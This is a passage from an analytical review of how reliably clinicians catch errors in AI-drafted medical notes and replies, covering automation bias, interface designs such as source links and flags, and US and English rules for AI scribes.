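Some physicians seem to have barely read the text before signing it. When a transcriptionist couldn't make out a word, they left a conspicuous blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Clinicians could also overlook flags in any other tool that relies on them, although Zhou and colleagues don't report how many blanks the physicians did fill in.

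Delay may have contributed, since a physician who signs a note days later may remember the patient but not the exact wording of a sentence. Half the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature after the transcriptionist returned them, and the average wait was over four days.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

In the paediatric trial and the dictation study, the reviewers knew their patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on patients they had never met, and on a different kind of text, AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how the researchers showed 20 primary care physicians 18 messages, each with a drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors. The physicians came from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington, and the researchers checked whether their edits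 removed the errors before the replies would have been sent.

According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which gives a catch rate of 25–35%. Partial corrections apparently count as failures, so some physicians may have noticed a problem without fully fixing it.

The experiment gave 20 physicians four chances each to catch an error, but all 80 chances involved the same four errors. Recruiting another hundred physicians would give a more precise catch rate for those four without showing how often physicians would catch other errors. The researchers also chose the errors, and a slightly more obvious set could have produced a much higher rate.

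Replies may be harder to review than summaries. A physician can check each sentence of a summary against the record, but a reply may also include advice, which the physician has to judge using medical knowledge. The results are therefore good evidence that doctors will send flawed AI text under their own names, but a poor estimate of the share of errors that would remain in a discharge summary after review.

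### Medical information and exam-style answers

Junior clinicians did even worse with medical information generated by GPT-4o. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) summarises a September 2026 study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians worked through simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection did not improve when the clinical stakes were higher.

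The last result may be compatible with the dictation study, where physicians removed significant errors more often than trivial ones, although the two seem to conflict. A physician who dictated a note knows what it should say, so a change that reverses the meaning can stand out. A reader of a simulated case may look harder when the stakes are high but still not know enough to recognise a plausible falsehood. It's also possible that readers don't look much harder when the patient isn't real.

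Ashoo doesn't say whether the clinicians had a source to check against, and notes that the results may not apply to experienced doctors. The study also tested general medical information, not summaries of a particular record. The 15.8% figure is therefore best read as a warning that detection can fall that low.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, asked trainees in general practice to judge answers and explanations from ChatGPT-4o. The trainees' average accuracy in detecting hallucinations was 55.0%. The researchers also calculated a measure called d′ (d-prime), which takes false alarms into account:

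d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of faulty answers a trainee rejects, F is the share of sound answers the trainee rejects, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0, because H and F are equal. The trainees averaged 0.39. At that level, a trainee who rejected half the faulty answers would also reject about 35% of the sound ones.

A catch rate doesn't measure how often reviewers damage correct text. A reviewer who deleted the whole draft would catch every error. The trainees' checks reduced the share of correct answers from 80.8% to 80.1% overall, and from 57.0% to 44.2% in professional practice. In that subject, the trainees must have made more correct answers wrong than they fixed. The risk is probably smaller for summaries, because a reviewer who doubts a sentence can check it against the record.

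Experience and training don't seem to remove the difficulty of catching errors. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions led AI-trained physicians to reason less well about diagnoses.

### Edited drafts that experts rate higher

A randomised pilot from Kyoto, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), gives a more favourable picture of clinician review, but it doesn't report what share of errors the physicians caught. The researchers randomised 21 physicians in an eye department, of whom 17 took part. Each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. Eight edited drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, while nine wrote from scratch using the same templates. Both groups could see and copy from the patient's record.

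Ophthalmologists then gave each document an overall score from 0 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

| | Unedited draft | Written from scratch | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Editing raised the scores by 1.8 and 2.7 points in Kyoto. In Seoul, Song and colleagues found that editing made notes more concise but no more correct. One difference is that the Kyoto physicians had more to repair, because the AI drafts there were worse than manually written notes, whereas the Seoul drafts were already better.

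Physicians in Kyoto also took longer. By the trial's estimates, they spent about six and a half minutes editing a summary, compared with half a minute per note in Seoul. The documents differed, so the comparison is rough. *For the record* reports an average of four and a half minutes for editing an ambient scribe's draft in simulation, which is closer to the Kyoto figure. Editing didn't clearly save the Kyoto physicians time over writing from scratch. Edited summaries took about a minute less and edited referrals about a minute more, but either difference could be due to chance.

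The scores combine accuracy with language and conciseness, so the rise could reflect better prose as well as fewer errors. The raters also scored hallucinations and possible harm separately, and the edited documents scored better than the unedited ones in most areas. But Takayama and colleagues didn't count the errors in each draft and check which ones the editing removed, so a document whose score rose from 6 to 8 could still contain a wrong dose.

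There are other reasons for caution. Only one ophthalmologist rated each case, and two of the five raters had also written the simulated records. The department had developed the software with a company. The blinding was also imperfect, since the raters correctly identified 60% of the edited summaries and 76% of those written from scratch.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

The next table compares the catch rates. It includes two results from earlier experiments on editing and on flags, because reviewers in both checked AI-written text against a record. For Bedi and colleagues, it uses only the reviews without flags.

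| Study | Reviewers and text | Did they know the patient? | What they could check against | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 6 emergency physicians, discharge note | From the record, having just written it up | Record | One invented treatment: 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Paediatric trial, described by Yesil | Emergency clinicians, 58 discharge documents | Presumably | Presumably the chart | Unsupported additions: 18 of 22 (82%) |
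| The same trial | The same | Presumably | Presumably the chart | Wrong expansions: 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 144 physicians, dictated notes | Yes | Memory of the dictation and patient | Significant errors: 20 of 41 (49%) |
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians, visit notes and hospital courses | No | Source text | Unsupported sentences: 47% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians, replies to patients | No | Patient's message | Planted errors: 25–35% |
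| Junior clinicians, described by Ashoo | Medical information from GPT-4o | No | Not stated | Hallucinations: 15.8% |

Catch rates range from 15.8% to 83%, and the paediatric trial alone covers most of that range. Its clinicians worked in the same department with the same software, but their catch rate differed by 55 percentage points between two kinds of error. Differences in the kinds of error could therefore explain much of the variation between studies, even if the reviewers were equally good.

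Knowing the patient probably helps clinicians notice an invented treatment, which they may remember not giving. It may help much less when the error is two or three familiar-looking words that they skim over. The paediatric clinicians missed most of the wrong abbreviations, although they had presumably just treated the children. The two lowest detection rates come from experiments with simulated patients, but unfamiliarity may not be the only reason, because those experiments also used replies and general medical information, which are harder to check against a record.

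The two highest rates are close to each other, and both are for content that had no basis in the case. Their agreement is limited evidence, because the Seoul figure is for a single error. Bedi and colleagues found a rate of only 47% for unsupported sentences, but a judge model had labelled those sentences, and some were borderline. Their clinicians may have left some inferences alone because they thought them reasonable. In an experiment with planted errors, by contrast, the researchers decide in advance what's wrong.

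This evidence includes almost nothing on omissions. The paediatric figures concern wrong text in the draft, and missing words in dictated notes differ from a missing test result. Without flags, the clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues found about half of the labelled omissions, but the researchers had asked them to look for missing content. A clinician who only reads the draft and signs it would probably find fewer.

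Most of the experiments also used only one interface, so they cannot show whether a low detection rate came from a poor display or an inattentive reader. An experiment has to vary the display to tell these apart, as Kambhamettu and colleagues did with source links and Bedi and colleagues did with flags.

### Errors left after review

The number of errors that reach the record depends on the draft as well as the reviewer:

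errors left = errors made × (1 − catch rate) + errors the reviewer adds

In the paediatric trial, the drafts had 44 errors in 58 documents, or 0.76 per document. The clinicians missed 45% of them, which left about 0.34 per document, not counting any errors they introduced. Wrongly expanded abbreviations accounted for 0.28 and unsupported additions for 0.07 (the sum differs because of rounding), although the drafts contained equal numbers of both. Stopping the model from expanding ambiguous abbreviations would therefore leave far fewer errors after review than preventing the same number of unsupported additions.

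The formula also shows how a better model and a better reviewer can substitute for each other. These are made-up variations on the trial's figures, again assuming that the reviewer adds no errors:

| Errors per draft | Catch rate | Errors left per 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 55% | 34 |
| 0.76 | 77.5% | 17 |
| 0.38 | 55% | 17 |
| 0.38 | 10% | 34 |

Halving the errors in the drafts prevents as many errors from getting through as raising the catch rate from 55% to 77.5%. But a better model may not bring the full benefit. As the last row shows, if clinicians come to trust it and their catch rate falls to 10%, as many errors get through as before. A smaller fall would cancel only part of the gain. A catch rate measured with one model also may not apply to its successor, which may remove the obvious errors and leave the ones that people miss.

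A very accurate draft that nobody reviews can be safer than a poor one that a clinician has checked. One of the best set-ups tested by Asgari and colleagues produced 12 hallucinations per hundred notes, compared with the 34 errors per hundred that remained in the paediatric documents after review. This comparison is only an illustration, because the two teams counted different things in different kinds of text. A hospital choosing a tool should weigh the errors in its drafts at least as heavily as the promise that a clinician will check them.

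Because catch rates are uncertain, so is the number of errors that would reach the record. Across all their set-ups, Asgari and colleagues found about 84 major hallucinations in 450 notes, or 187 per thousand notes. If clinicians caught 82% of them, about 34 per thousand notes would reach the record, compared with about 157 at the junior clinicians' catch rate of 15.8%. Existing experiments don't show where a given hospital's clinicians fall between these two rates, or whether they fall between them at all.

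### Why rare errors are hard to measure

A hospital could measure its own catch rate, but the better its tool, the more work this takes. To estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

n = 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.1)² ≈ 96 errors

This is a number of errors, and the hospital first has to find them. Someone must check every statement in every draft against its source, because nobody has reported the missed errors. At the pace of the clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact, checking one of Asgari and colleagues' notes, which averaged 29 sentences, would take about 72 minutes.

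| Errors counted | Errors per note | Notes to check | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hallucinations, average set-up | 0.42 | About 225 | About 270 |
| Major hallucinations, average set-up | 0.19 | About 515 | About 620 |
| All hallucinations, one of the best set-ups | 0.12 | 800 | About 960 |

These estimates assume one checker and one overall rate. The paediatric trial shows why an overall rate isn't enough, and measuring two kinds of error separately would require about 96 errors of each kind. Sentences in visit notes may be quicker to check than the hospital-course statements in VeriFact, which came from much longer records. But even if checking took a third of the time, the work would still need hundreds of hours for a good tool.

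The checkers miss things as well. In the dictation study, two annotators independently searched 33 notes for errors. They found 329 between them, but only 171 of these were found by both. If each had found 79 that the other missed, a standard estimate of the number that neither found would be

79 × 79 / 171 ≈ 36

The formula assumes that an error one annotator overlooks is no harder than average for the other to find. Some errors are hard for everyone to find, so the true number is probably higher. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary English words, but 32 concerned clinical information. Errors of this kind that both annotators missed are left out of the denominator, which makes the clinicians' catch rate look higher than it is.

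Planting errors avoids most of this labour, because the researchers know where every planted error is. It also lets them test rare but dangerous errors, such as a tenfold overdose, without waiting for a model to make them. But the resulting workload is unusual. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 4 of 18 drafts (22%) were wrong. A clinician who meets that many errors in one sitting may become suspicious and read more closely than one who has signed 200 good drafts in a row. On the other hand, participants in a simulation could be less careful than at work, because no patient suffers if they miss something.

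A direct test would give two groups of clinicians the same ten planted errors, spread over 20 drafts in one group and 200 in the other. If the second group caught far fewer, simulations with frequent errors would overstate how often clinicians catch errors made by accurate tools. The experiment would be expensive because clinicians would spend most of their time on drafts without planted errors, but they would also spend most of their time on error-free drafts when reviewing an accurate model's work.

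## Why reviewers miss errors and which interface changes help

Clinicians miss an error in a draft either because they never check the sentence or because they check it and don't see the problem. Source links mostly help with sentences that a reviewer would otherwise skip. They help much less when a doctor compares "Known MS" in the source with "History of multiple sclerosis" in the draft and doesn't consider that MS could also mean mitral stenosis.

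### Automation bias

Striking evidence of automation bias comes from radiology. In the 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

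| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly, right suggestion | Graded correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists graded more than half of the images wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm because it also includes any help readers got from correct suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, Sánchez (2026) adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the error rate was far higher than in systems used in practice.

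*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026) describes a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

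The physicians who received flawed advice in half their cases put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of all their cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. This difference understates the effect of a wrong suggestion because the 76.1% includes cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well with sound advice, the first group was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7).

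Both experiments concern diagnosis rather than the review of summaries. A wrong draft may influence a clinician just as strongly, but the clinician can usually check it against the source text, whereas a radiologist reading an ambiguous image has no text to check.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. If the same holds for drafts, a label such as "AI-generated" probably won't make reviewers much more careful.

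### Fluent wording

Reviewers have no reason to stop at an error that reads well. This could explain why physicians in the dictation study corrected nonsense far more often than missing words, although nonsense may just be easier to recognise as wrong.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public whether moles in photographs were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4V. Wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points without the explanation and by 21.1 points with it. Correct answers raised accuracy by 8.6 points without the explanation and by 13.4 points with it.

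GPT-4V wrote its explanations to fit the AI's answer, so when the AI called a harmless mole melanoma, GPT-4V described features that sounded like melanoma. Participants may have responded to these reasons more than to the polished prose. The primary care physicians in the same project did not show this pattern. Sánchez considers it plausible but untested that fluency worsens automation bias among clinicians.

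Researchers could test whether polished writing makes errors harder to spot by planting the same errors in polished and clumsy versions of the same draft. If reviewers missed more errors in the polished version, developers would have a reason to present medications and test results as terse lists.

### The cost of searching the record

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept a wrong answer because checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. A simple version of this idea for summaries is that checking a statement pays when

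p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the statement is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the harm the error would do, and c is the effort the check takes. To compare L and c, both can be measured in seconds of a clinician's time, with L as the time worth spending to prevent the error.

Suppose that searching the record takes 60 seconds per statement and following a one-click link takes 10. The other numbers are also invented, with p at 0.02 and d at 0.9:

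| Statement | L | p × d × L | Worth a 60-second search? | Worth a 10-second click? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily | 2 hours | 130 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Chest X-ray normal | 20 minutes | 22 seconds | No | Yes |
| How the patient travelled to the clinic | 2 minutes | 2 seconds | No | No |

The link helps most with moderately important statements, such as the one about the X-ray, because a careful clinician would check the anticoagulant dose even without a link, and the bus journey doesn't need checking.

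Reviewers don't know p, so they act on their estimate of it. Suppose 200 good drafts in a row have convinced a clinician that only one statement in 500 is wrong, when the true rate is still one in 50. The benefit of checking the X-ray then seems to be about 2 seconds, and even using the one-click link no longer seems worthwhile. Automation bias can therefore cancel much of the benefit of a good link.

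Incentives also affect whether reviewers catch errors. When Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants more for correct answers in one of their experiments, participants accepted fewer wrong answers. In a hospital, the clinician does the work of checking, but a missed error mostly harms the patient. A tired clinician may therefore act as if L were smaller than it is.

Making a check easier helps only if the check reveals the error. If d is only 0.3 for the misread "MS", seven in ten reviewers would miss the error even if all of them clicked. The interface would have to make the mismatch more visible, for example by highlighting the valve area as well as "MS".

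### What is absent

No version of this calculation applies to an omission, because the draft has no statement to check. To find one unaided, the reviewer has to read the record, or at least the parts likely to contain something important. Here are the times for a draft of 30 statements and a record of 580 sentences, at an invented reading speed of 3 seconds per sentence:

| Task | Without links | With links |
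|---|---|---|
| Check all 30 statements | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Read the record for omissions | 29 minutes | 29 minutes |

Source links save 25 minutes on the first task but no time on the second. Highlights on the source don't help with the second task either, because they mark the passages that the draft's content came from. They could even do harm by drawing the reviewer's attention away from the rest of the source.

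Some evidence for this danger comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also spent less time looking at these cases. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but flags for omissions could plausibly have the same effect. For example, a clinician might more easily skip "Repeat potassium in one week" in a record where other lines have flags and this one doesn't.

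A short checklist seems more practical than reading everything. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that the scribes most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported, and suggests focusing review on them. A clinician who was in the room could check these from memory in under a minute. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* identifies prompts about missed assessments, such as a patient's risk or forensic history, as a possible safety net.

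Such prompts are based on what a note of that type should contain rather than on the patient's record. A discharge checklist with a line for pending tests would remind the reviewer to look for the potassium test, but it would not help with an unusual item that nobody thought to list.

### The understanding that comes from writing

A clinician who writes a note has to decide what matters and how the findings fit together. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, connect this with the generation effect, the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they only read it. A clinician who starts from an AI draft without first working out the case has no account of their own to compare it with, and may adopt the draft's account, including its mistakes.

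This argument is good but has little direct evidence. Most of the emergency physicians in Seoul who had just written up a case spotted the treatment that the model had invented, but the study had no group that edited without writing first. Raka and colleagues report that no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in AI-written notes, or whether they still develop the reasoning that trainees used to learn by writing notes themselves. They are particularly worried about trainees, who are still learning the skills that review requires and are at the stage when leaving the work to the software is most tempting. Trainees also have a strong incentive to use AI scribes. In one large evaluation, the scribes saved resident physicians 94 minutes per eight scheduled hours, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all adopters.

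Clinicians could also lose skill more generally. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. After their centres introduced AI that marks polyps, they found precancerous polyps in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI, down from 28.4%. Other changes over the same months may have contributed to the drop. The study is also only a loose analogy, because spotting a polyp is quite different from judging a summary.

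How much understanding clinicians lose by not writing a summary themselves probably depends on the kind of summary. The loss should be largest for the assessment and plan, where clinicians do most of their thinking as they write. They lose little when AI writes a digest of a long record, because they would never have written one themselves.

### Why studies of explanations disagree

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), explanations did not help people notice when an AI system was wrong. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and they did not improve the accuracy of person and AI together. The study used three sets of tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

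Vasconcelos and colleagues got a different result with mazes. An AI that was right 80% of the time named one of four exits, and for some participants it also drew a path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. People who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers in large mazes, which took real effort to solve alone, but the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In further experiments, people over-relied on the AI less when the explanation was easier to follow.

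The results are consistent if an explanation helps only when it lets a person find a mistake with less effort than redoing the task. The path in the maze did this, because anyone who followed it would come to the wall. A paragraph arguing for an answer may take as long to evaluate as the original question. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy.

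That pessimism doesn't apply to much of a clinical summary. A dose, a date or a test result is usually somewhere in the record, and a source link shows it, just as the drawn path shows the wall. That may be why links helped so much in the reading experiment by Kambhamettu and colleagues. A written explanation of why the model included a dose would probably help much less. Inferences and omissions remain hard to verify with either a link or an explanation.

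The dermatology project seems to reach a more reassuring conclusion, that doctors can handle explanations even when the AI is wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Nature Medicine published the work in August 2026, and says physicians' accuracy held steady under bad advice. The 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Xu and colleagues found that AI assistance raised the share of correct first diagnoses by about 21 points, and that wrong AI answers had almost no effect.

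The small effect of wrong advice on the physicians is weak evidence that they are safe from it. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A clinician reviewing a summary of a familiar patient starts with far more knowledge, so their accuracy could fall much further. Medical students followed the AI more than physicians did, which suggests that expertise gives some protection.

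Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, also reports that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. In the preprint, they did 8.1 points better than clinicians who also saw written explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). This result doesn't justify removing explanations from a clinical tool.

### Design changes and their evidence

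The proposed remedies act on different parts of the problem, and few of the experiments used summaries.

| Change | What it should do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | Make checking cheaper | Experiment on medical notes and summaries |
| Flags | Point to the statements most likely to be wrong | Experiments on summaries and on diagnosis |
| Reading the record first | Give the reviewer an independent view | Experiments on diagnosis |
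| Required confirmation | Stop the reviewer from skipping dangerous items | Experiment outside medicine |
| Planted errors | Keep the reviewer expecting mistakes | Proposed for training |
| Training in review | Improve both the choice of checks and the checks | Proposed, with indirect evidence from diagnosis |

**Reading the record before the draft.** Doctors often like to look at the evidence themselves before seeing an AI's output. *Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that helps trainee eye doctors read retinal scans. It shows a heat map of where experts would look and drafts an editable list of findings. In a study of the heat map alone, the residents tended to form an impression of the scan before switching the map on, and their diagnoses were about as accurate with it as without it.

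Whether the AI's opinion came first or second made little difference to accuracy in two larger experiments. In one of them, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), 70 clinicians worked through written cases. They scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% without AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Because the AI scored about 90% on its own, the trial mostly tested what happens when the advice is worth following.

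In the dermatology project, physicians were about equally accurate whether they saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, because those who saw the AI first were more often "deferential", meaning that they never got a case right when the AI was wrong. This is a poor measure of deference when the task is so hard. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong AI answers, so if these cases were of average difficulty, roughly 74% of physicians who ignored the AI completely would still count as deferential (0.885, the chance of getting one case wrong, to the power of 2.5).

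These trials don't settle the question for summaries. Reading 580 sentences before opening the draft would take the time the draft was meant to save, but reading a short note first is feasible. For a long record, the clinician could write down three things the summary must contain, then look for them in the draft. This would take perhaps half a minute and, unlike most remedies, could reveal omissions.

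The model should probably not see the clinician's list of diagnoses before it writes, because a draft that repeats the clinician's first impression is a poor check on it. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first.

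**Confirming high-risk items.** Software can prevent clinicians from continuing until they have confirmed each high-risk statement. Li and colleagues propose making clinicians explicitly keep, edit or delete every suggested finding, but they did not test this. In the version they tested, eight residents kept 85.5% of the suggestions, and their average time editing comments fell from 7.2 to 2.4 seconds per eye. The residents recorded about five findings for each diseased eye, so they can't have spent long checking each one unless they had already done so while looking at the scan.

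Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an earlier non-medical experiment on "cognitive forcing", in which the software makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and they did best with the designs they liked least. Hospitals should therefore expect complaints, which don't by themselves show that a design has failed.

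Clinicians can also click through confirmation boxes without checking the statements. If they had to confirm all 30, they could finish in a minute at two seconds each. It seems better to reserve the boxes for a few items, such as changed doses, allergies and diagnoses that the model expanded from an abbreviation. For the invented patient, the box could show "MS" with the whole source line and offer both "multiple sclerosis" and "mitral stenosis", so that the clinician has to choose a diagnosis rather than approve the model's.

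**Showing only a few flags, and making them easy to dismiss, may help.** Some residents in the Co-Annotator studies found the heat map overwhelming, and one asked for two or three main points of interest. This is a preference, and Li and colleagues have not yet compared a sparse display with a full one. But it is consistent with alert fatigue, in which hospital staff stop responding to alerts because so many are false.

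Sánchez reports that about 88% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model were false, so a nurse or doctor has to look into about eight alerts to find one real case. The omission flags in the study by Bedi and colleagues were only slightly better, with about one in six matching a labelled omission. If each flag takes 10 seconds to check, finding an omission takes roughly a minute. That would be well worth it for a missed potassium test, but the reviewer may give up after the first five false alarms.

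The best evidence that flags can counter automation bias comes from diagnosis. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each suggestion, a numerical rating and a traffic light, both based on the average judgement of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

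The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light caused the effect. Other models may also detect deliberate, clinically significant errors more easily than the mistakes a good model makes by itself. Still, using judges from several model families is sensible for summaries, because a judge from the same family as the drafting model may miss the same errors. The summary study by Bedi and colleagues found that flags did not clearly improve the final text, so a hospital should test whether a traffic light works better before relying on it.

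Clinicians should be able to dismiss a flag with one click, but the software should record each dismissal. If clinicians dismiss nearly every flag of one kind, the developer can raise the threshold for those flags or remove them. A high dismissal rate could also mean that clinicians have stopped reading the flags, so someone needs to check a sample of the dismissed ones.

Planting an occasional error in the summaries gives clinicians a reason to keep looking for real ones. It would also make it easy to measure the share of errors they catch. If 50 clinicians each saw two planted errors a week, a hospital would have 100 results every week, enough for a rough estimate.

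An error planted in a live record could reach a patient. The software could restore the correct text before sign-off, but a doctor might already have phoned a pharmacy about a false dose. Practice drafts of old cases are safer, though clinicians who know they are practising may read more carefully than usual. Until someone compares these approaches, planting errors in live records seems hard to justify.

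**Training in review.** Raka and colleagues propose teaching four skills: finding errors, judging whether a note reflects the reasoning of the visit, writing a note without AI, and knowing when to trust the tool. Trainees would correct notes with planted errors, starting with one obvious type and then moving to subtler ones. They would also rate their confidence in each review and compare it with the share of errors they caught. The framework is new and untested. In May 2026, Raka and colleagues reviewed public materials from 25 American medical schools and found no curriculum that explicitly covered AI scribes.

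In the trial where AI-trained physicians followed ChatGPT's planted errors, every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps. The course also covered language models in general, whereas Raka and colleagues propose repeated practice on notes with feedback on each missed error. A teaching hospital could test this proposal by randomly assigning some residents to the exercises and, months later, counting the errors each group leaves in new drafts.

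## Sign-off, responsibility and monitoring in use

Signing a draft makes a clinician responsible for it but doesn't show that they checked it. Regulators mostly require or assume this check without requiring anyone to measure how well it works.

### The US exemption for software that clinicians can check

In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA (2026), the federal agency that regulates devices, explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it last reissued on 29 January. The software has to meet four criteria, which Congress set in 2016:

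1. It does not process medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries", with discharge papers as its example, among the functions that meet the third criterion. But the programs it describes are modest. One gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up for a clinician preparing discharge papers. A model that writes a whole hospital course does considerably more, so its developer would have to argue by analogy that it also meets the criterion.

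A closer example is radiology software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with one diagnostic recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on this software as long as a professional reviews and finalises the summary. If the software also analyses the image, the FDA treats it as a device and intends to oversee it.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the software's inputs, explaining in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and telling the user when expected information is missing. Source links provide some of this, but they don't show which notes the software never opened. The FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload, which would be hard with the 71 omission flags per hospital course in the tests by Bedi and colleagues.

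The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review, and it also cites automation bias as a concern. For other software, it says only that developers may sometimes need usability testing, and it sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch. A summariser with a good source link for every sentence could plausibly meet the criterion even if busy clinicians rarely clicked the links.

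The guidance is not binding, and American oversight may change. *Health IT news and digital transformation trends* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports on a draft Senate bill that would clarify which federal agency oversees healthcare AI. It also reports that a new federal rule has dropped some disclosure requirements for certified record systems, although Epic says it will keep giving hospitals its documentation and evaluation tools.

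### Ambient scribes in England

NHS England has relaxed its position on AI scribes. Version 2 of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advised that a product that summarises with generative AI would probably count as a medical device. On 29 July 2026, the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, published new guidance. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, explains that some products that only transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Products meant to support diagnosis or treatment still count as medical devices.

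These scribes therefore escape device regulation partly because a clinician reviews their output, which makes it more important to know whether the review works. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026) reports that the UK government is introducing monitoring of AI medical devices throughout their use. The scheme presumably wouldn't cover a scribe that isn't a device, leaving the hospital and the supplier to monitor it.

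NHS England says users must review and approve AI output before anyone relies on it for a patient's care. Hospital boards are responsible for training, incident reporting and continuing oversight, and should consider automation bias. The scribe guidance calls for regular audits of the notes, and NHS England wants hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The letter sets no target for how many errors reviewers should catch.

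Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) describes separate guidance from April, under which professionals remain fully responsible for the record's accuracy. It recommends additional validation when a scribe translates. This is sensible, but a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't do it alone.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

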